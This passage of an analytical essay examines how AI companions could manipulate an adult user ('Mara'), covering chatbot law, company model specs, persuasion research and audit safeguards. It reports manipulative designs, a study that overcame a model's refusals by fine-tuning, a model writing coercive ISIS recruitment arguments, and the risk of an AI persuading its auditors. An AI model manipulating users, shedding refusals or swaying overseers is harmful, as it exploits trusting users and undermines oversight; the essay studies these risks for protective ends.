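JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Several states modelled their proposals on California's. Most proposals require reminders that the chatbot isn't human, suicide protocols and annual reports, and ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. These provisions can help adults, and some go beyond disclosure, but limits on manipulative design usually appear among the protections for minors. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August. One federal bill, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from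 AI companions and would affect adults mainly by requiring them to prove their age.

Virginia could do more for adults by following the recommendations in the same report. JCOTS suggests forbidding designs that make it harder to leave a chat or delete an account than to stay, which would cover much of the guilt-tripping. It also suggests that chatbots should by default be less flattering, less human-like and incapable of romance, and that users should need an account to change this. Some adults would find the default irritating, but many people now drift into a romance with an AI without deciding to, and having to change a setting would give them a chance to decide.

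American legislators also have to consider free speech. JCOTS describes an unsettled debate over whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech and whether users have a right to receive them. Balkin's idea could help, because it justifies restricting a trusted party without restricting everyone else. Khan and Pozen doubted that the Supreme Court would accept this reasoning even for personal data.

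The European Union goes further for adults. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Misleading Mara into risking all her savings might qualify, but making her feel guilty about a monthly subscription probably would not. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it is unclear whether loneliness counts.

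In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that come closest to a duty of loyalty. Under the draft, providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They may not use emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and they must let users leave easily. The final rules may differ from the draft. Chinese providers must also follow the state's restrictions on content, so a companion barred from exploiting its user might still not be free to speak honestly to her.

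The table applies these rules to Mara, who is an adult and knows that her companion is an AI.

| Rule | Secret commission on the fund | Guilt at renewal | Discouraging other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary loyalty, if a court applied it | Forbidden | Forbidden if it exploits her confidences | Forbidden if the aim is to keep her paying |
| California's and New York's companion laws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
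| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Forbidden only if it meets the strict conditions | Unlikely to meet them | Forbidden only if it meets them |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Forbidden if an emotional trap led to an unreasonable decision | Forbidden if it obstructs her leaving | Forbidden as a design goal |

General consumer law may fill some of the gaps. Figueroa examines how existing European and US rules on commercial manipulation could apply to advertising in AI companions. Those rules are better suited to a hidden commission than to a companion that gradually persuades its user to stop seeing her sister.

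### What the companies have promised

AI companies' own rules for their models protect adults better on paper than the American companion laws do. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not encourage people to rely on it unless this is in their genuine interest. Businesses that build products on Claude may change its persona, but they may not direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, and it forbids steering users by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Under either document, a companion should neither plead with Mara to renew nor turn her against her sister.

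But these documents mainly govern what a model does. Users can't readily enforce them in court, and the companies can rewrite them. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective at preventing harm.

Companies also differ in how they earn money. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, labeled and separate from the answers, while Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of them. OpenAI's arrangement resembles the separation that would protect Mara, as long as advertisers can't influence the answers. Either company could later change its policy.

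A fiduciary has less freedom to change the terms or walk away. Leib points out that lawyers, for example, have only a limited right to drop a client. According to Figueroa, a popular "boyfriend app" in China closed abruptly in 2023 and left a group of women in distress. A provider with duties like a lawyer's could still close an unprofitable service, but it would have to give users fair warning and time to save their conversations.

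## What changes as systems become more capable

Providers regularly replace the models behind their companions with newer ones, so the gap in persuasive skill between Mara and her companion will probably widen if she stays. The problems of consent and autonomy could worsen gradually, or there could be a level of skill beyond which her agreement no longer gives anyone permission. Which is more likely depends on how persuasive skill grows and whether its effects build up over many conversations.

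### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Several of these researchers later ran the contests between AI and expert humans.

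| Change | Extra persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 pp | Higher, among models with the same later training |
| Further training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 pp, possibly chance | 4.9 pp more accurate claims |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | 2.3 pp | 2.2 pp fewer accurate claims |
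| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp | 16 pp fewer accurate claims for the most persuasive model |
| Information about the user | 0.4 pp | – |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. The trend implies that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the largest model of 2025 would be only about 3.2 percentage points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 percentage points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently.

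Using a second model, called a reward model, to choose a small open model's replies raised their persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a provider doesn't need a very large model to run a persuasive companion. The method added only 0.6 percentage points on average to models that large companies had already finished training, perhaps because each model's possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

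The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations with known results. A companion provider with a million users who each talk to it once a day would collect that many conversations in about an hour and a half, and would later learn which users renewed their subscriptions. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on renewals as on political opinions, but a provider would have plenty of data to try it.

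The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 percentage points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, since one model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A provider that trains a companion only to be convincing could therefore make it less honest without intending to.

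The models in these experiments had at most some demographic and political details and a short explanation of the person's view, far less than Mara's companion has learned from fourteen months of confidences. The small effect of personal information is therefore less reassuring for her than it seems. Personal information may also matter more outside politics. Results from the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people discussed relationship problems, suggested that personalisation may affect how receptive people are to advice.

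Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which training works in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). They started with a small open model that still refused to write persuasively, although its publisher had altered it to refuse less. They overcame this by training it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed more minds. In the experiment, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny.

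After training on persuasive arguments, the model changed readers' opinions by 73% more on average than it had after the conspiracy stage, though this difference was modest compared with how much readers varied. The final stage produced no measurable further change. Texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral ones, even though GPT-4 was told to persuade and given information about each reader.

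Dalmiere and colleagues say their result agrees with the larger study, but further training on successful examples was the method that failed there. Part of their gain may have come from teaching the model to write ordinary arguments instead of imitating conspiracy websites. The last training stage also reused data from the one before, so the model may have had little left to learn. Participants read fixed texts instead of holding conversations, and the researchers did not preregister their plan.

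Despite this conflict, both studies show that targeted training can make a small model more persuasive. A change in how the provider trains Mara's companion could therefore affect her more than a switch to a larger model, and she would be less likely to hear about the change in training.

### Early warnings and reasons for doubt

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an early and openly speculative warning, quotes the computer engineer Wei Dai, who imagined systems that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion to any audience. Nobody could then join a discussion without risking having their values "hijacked". The essay also discusses whether most people already live in such a world. If so, it would be sensible for them to ignore elaborate arguments and consider who is making them.

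Many people are on their guard with a clever salesman. This defence works much less well against an AI companion, because its user has usually decided to trust it long before it argues for anything that matters.

Persuasion may also have limits. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the rising cost of computing power and theories that people can be moved only so far. They think the most important obstacle may be that few people will sit through long, demanding political conversations unless they are paid. In their report on the contests with experts, they add that, across a whole population, how often a message reaches people can matter more than how persuasive it is.

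The results so far also suggest that persuasive skill is growing slowly. The AI systems in the 2026 contests moved people by about 13 percentage points, less than the 15.9 points that the earlier study estimated for its best combination. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different issues and comparison groups, and the models tested are older than current ones. But these figures don't suggest that persuasive skill has risen as steeply as skill in mathematics or programming.

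These doubts are weaker for AI companions, which talk with their users every night. People have always had to deal with liars, so it would be surprising if a stranger could overturn a person's plans in an afternoon, but it is much less surprising when a husband or an old friend does so over several years.

### Whether many small pushes add up

In the contests with experts, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp within about ten months. The following calculation is only an illustration. If the effect shrank at a steady rate over ten months, the share that survived each month was

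(1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.826, or about 83%.

Suppose an AI gives the same person one equally strong push a month. After each push, the total effect is 12.9 points plus 83% of the previous total. It therefore climbs towards

12.9 / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 points.

Now suppose each push is half as strong as the last, perhaps because she has already heard the best arguments. The total then peaks at about 17 points after the third push and falls after that.

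The total effect of repeated persuasion also depends on how fast each effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If effects kept shrinking that fast, the total from equal monthly pushes would level off at only 20 to 22 points. But almost nothing would then remain after ten months, whereas some of the effect did remain in the later contests. A drop to 40% in the first month followed by a slower decline would fit both results, and the total would then level off at about 62 points.

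The answer depends on how much the tenth or hundredth attempt at persuasion moves someone compared with the first, which nobody has measured. The calculation also ignores limits on how far a person can move. Someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can't move up by 74 points, and people may resist more firmly as an argument takes them further from where they began. Nor does it include other influences, such as a sister who argues the other way.

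*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closest to collecting the right data. In the study, 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they rated how far it had changed their views and how firmly they still held their original position. These ratings can show whether the reported effects grew or shrank over the month, but not how much of the change the AI caused, because no group talked about something unrelated. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, rather than push everyone towards a chosen conclusion.

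### Degrees or a threshold

Suppose 30% of people would agree to an offer without any persuasion. As the persuader improves, it becomes less likely that someone who agreed would have done so without persuasion, according to the earlier formula for how much an agreement shows.

| Share of the others whom the persuader wins over | Chance that a person who agreed would have agreed anyway |
|---|---|
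| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 30% |

The decline in this table is gradual, and most of it comes early. The figure falls by 32 points as the AI goes from persuading no reluctant people to persuading a fifth of them, but by only 2 points as it goes from persuading 90% of them to persuading all of them. Most of the problem with consent would therefore arise before an AI became irresistible.

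How an AI persuades doesn't provide an obvious threshold either. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that there may be "no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion", for instance when someone selects facts to support a case. Successive models could get slightly better at selecting facts each year without ever using a new kind of persuasion.

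The user's surroundings could still produce something like a threshold. In the illustration, the total effect of equal monthly pushes levels off at 26 points if half of it carries over from each month to the next, but at 74 points if 83% does. Persuasion probably fades partly because people hear other opinions. If Mara's companion became her only regular company, the effect of each push might last longer, and the total could rise steeply even if the companion became no more persuasive.

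Decisions can also turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. Mara's support for moving might fall by a point a month without affecting her life until it is too low for her to accept the job. She might not notice the growing problem until it had caused her a large loss.

The only real threshold is the point at which a persuader succeeds regardless of what the person wants. Beyond that point, even a sincere and well-informed yes is not valid consent. No experiment has shown persuasion close to that strong.

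### The judging problem

As an AI companion becomes more persuasive, a person's own judgment of whether its influence on them is good becomes weaker evidence, because the companion can influence that judgment too.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a companion's advice is good. If the companion is a mediocre persuader, Mara approves of 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, so advice she approves of has a 67% chance of being good (80 / (80 + 40)). If it is a brilliant persuader, she approves of 95% of the good advice and 90% of the bad. The chance that advice she approves of is good falls to 51%, although she approves more often and may feel just as sure.

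The same thing can go wrong in training. Asking a thousand users whether an answer convinced them costs much less than having experts find out whether it was right. A company that relies on users' approval will reward persuasive answers along with correct ones. As the model becomes more skilled, users' approval becomes a less reliable sign that an answer is correct rather than just persuasive.

People can escape the judging problem when they can check a claim against what happens. If a companion says that a train leaves at nine, its user will soon find out whether that's true. It is harder to judge whether a fund is a good investment, since a bad one can do well for years. It is harder still to judge whether Mara was right to refuse the job, because she will never find out how her life would have gone if she had taken it.

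She can protect her judgement a little by writing down, before she asks the companion about the job, what would make her take it and what would count as a mistake a year later. The companion could still persuade her to revise the list, but she would at least see that she had revised it.

Researchers could test how strongly a user's conviction indicates that an AI is right by having the same AI argue for an option with some people and against it with others. If nearly everyone in both groups ended up convinced, their conviction would depend on which side they had heard and would be little evidence of which side was right. The experiment would have to use small decisions, and the researchers would have to tell people afterwards what they had done.

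### Safeguards against a growing gap

Limiting an AI to human speed and length may be a simple safeguard, since in the contests with experts an AI limited this way was no more persuasive than coached debaters. But on a 100-point scale, people rated the limited AI's arguments and what they had learned from it nearly 12 points lower, and rated it 7.5 points more human-like. A companion that seemed more human but offered less information might serve a lonely user poorly.

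Limiting the length of each reply also does little to limit persuasion over a long relationship. If Mara's companion sent her 20 replies of 50 words every evening, she would have read 400,000 words after 400 evenings, as much as several novels. A future model might also be much more persuasive in 50 words than a debater could be. Such limits make more sense at particular moments, such as when a user is about to move her savings.

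A second AI could advise the human partner, much as a solicitor does in cases of undue influence. Unlike a human adviser, it can improve as fast as the companion does. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to change people's eating habits while a second AI took part in the conversation. When the second AI had first got to know people through an icebreaker and then remained unpersuaded, their attitudes moved less than without a second AI.

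This is encouraging, but the second AI may have helped only because people tend to go along with others. In the same experiment, people who had done the icebreaker changed their attitudes more if the second AI let itself be persuaded than if it kept disagreeing. A provider could exploit this by supplying a friendly, supposedly independent adviser that always ends up agreeing with the companion.

Even with an honest adviser, Mara would have to choose between two skilled persuaders, and she might choose the more eloquent one. The adviser would help most if it gave her things to check, such as the fund's charges or a question the companion had avoided. It should also run on a different model from the companion's, because two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

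Human friends can't keep up with AI in argument, but they don't need to. Mara's sister knew her long before the companion did, and can remind Mara that she used to want to live in another city. The sister doesn't have to refute forty facts to say this. She will also be affected if Mara becomes unhappy, so she has her own reasons to be careful.

This safeguard could weaken just as people need it more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, or to a group with no AI. If sycophantic AI has the effect in the title, its users may turn less often to the people who could correct it. Friends may also ask an AI what to tell Mara. If her sister asks the same model that runs the companion,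 Mara won't get an independent opinion.

Outside audits don't depend on the user noticing anything. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a paper from the research group FAR.AI, introduces a test of whether models will attempt harmful persuasion, not whether they succeed. When told to persuade a user to join ISIS, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote empathetic and coercive arguments. An auditor could use the same method to test whether an AI companion will discourage a user from seeing her friends.

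An auditor needs to know how a companion affects real users as well as what it is willing to do. The provider could measure this effect by giving a random group of users a version with no instructions to sell to them or keep them subscribed. If far fewer people in that group renewed, something in the ordinary version would be leading others to stay. The auditor would then have to find out whether the cause was pleading or better conversation.

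Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with its own aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Auditors should therefore rely on counts and comparisons rather than long conversations with the model about its behavior. They also need to guard their evidence. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share most transcripts from the contests, partly because they show which conversations worked and others could use them to train persuasive models.

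### The benevolent persuader

Suppose the law made every provider loyal, so that each companion worked only for its user. A very capable companion might then persuade Mara only towards what was good for her, and it might succeed every time it tried.

The case for thinking that benevolence is enough rests on judging influence by its effects. We mostly object to persuasive companies because they make us fatter, poorer or lonelier. If a companion made Mara healthier and closer to her sister, it would be strange to complain that it was too persuasive. Somebody will influence her anyway, and an advertiser or a bad-tempered friend would do it with less care. Many people would also gladly accept such help. A man who has failed to stop smoking nine times may want a companion that can talk him out of it every time he reaches for a cigarette.

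The smoker's case is convincing because the companion is helping him reach a goal he freely chose. An emergency can also justify strong persuasion without a prior request. If someone is about to kill himself, hardly anyone would want his companion to be less persuasive out of respect for his independence.

Suppose Mara has a job offer in another city and leans towards staying, but her AI companion correctly believes she would be happier if she moved. If the companion is certain to persuade her to accept, her own thinking can no longer affect the outcome once the companion has formed its view. She would have a good life, but one that the companion had chosen for her. Some people would accept that, but many would rather make a few of their own mistakes, much as they would rather raise their children imperfectly than hand them to a better parent.

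A defender of benevolence could reply that making her own decisions is part of what is good for Mara, so a truly benevolent companion would hold back, give her its reasons and let her weigh them. This seems right, but it changes the claim. Benevolence is now enough only because it includes a limit on how much the companion persuades her.

Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want that limit. A companion can be benevolent and still be wrong about what is good for someone. When Mara refuses advice that sounds good, her refusal may be the first sign that the companion has overlooked something, such as how much she would miss her sister. If the companion can overcome every refusal, it loses this information and will confidently repeat its mistakes. If all of a provider's companions share one mistaken view of a good life, that mistake could affect a million people.

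If her companion always succeeded in persuading her, Mara also couldn't tell whether it was benevolent or selfish, since she would end up content with its advice either way. Outsiders might find out by looking at how her life had gone, but they would need a standard for a good life that didn't come from the companion.

A loyal and highly skilled companion should therefore use its full persuasive ability only for goals the user has set herself and could still change, or to prevent grave harm. On open questions about how to live, it should leave her a real chance of saying no. In the case of the job, it could tell her once, plainly, that it thinks she would be happier in the other city, and then help her test that view. She might spend a week there, talk to people who had moved, and then take some days without the companion's advice before deciding.
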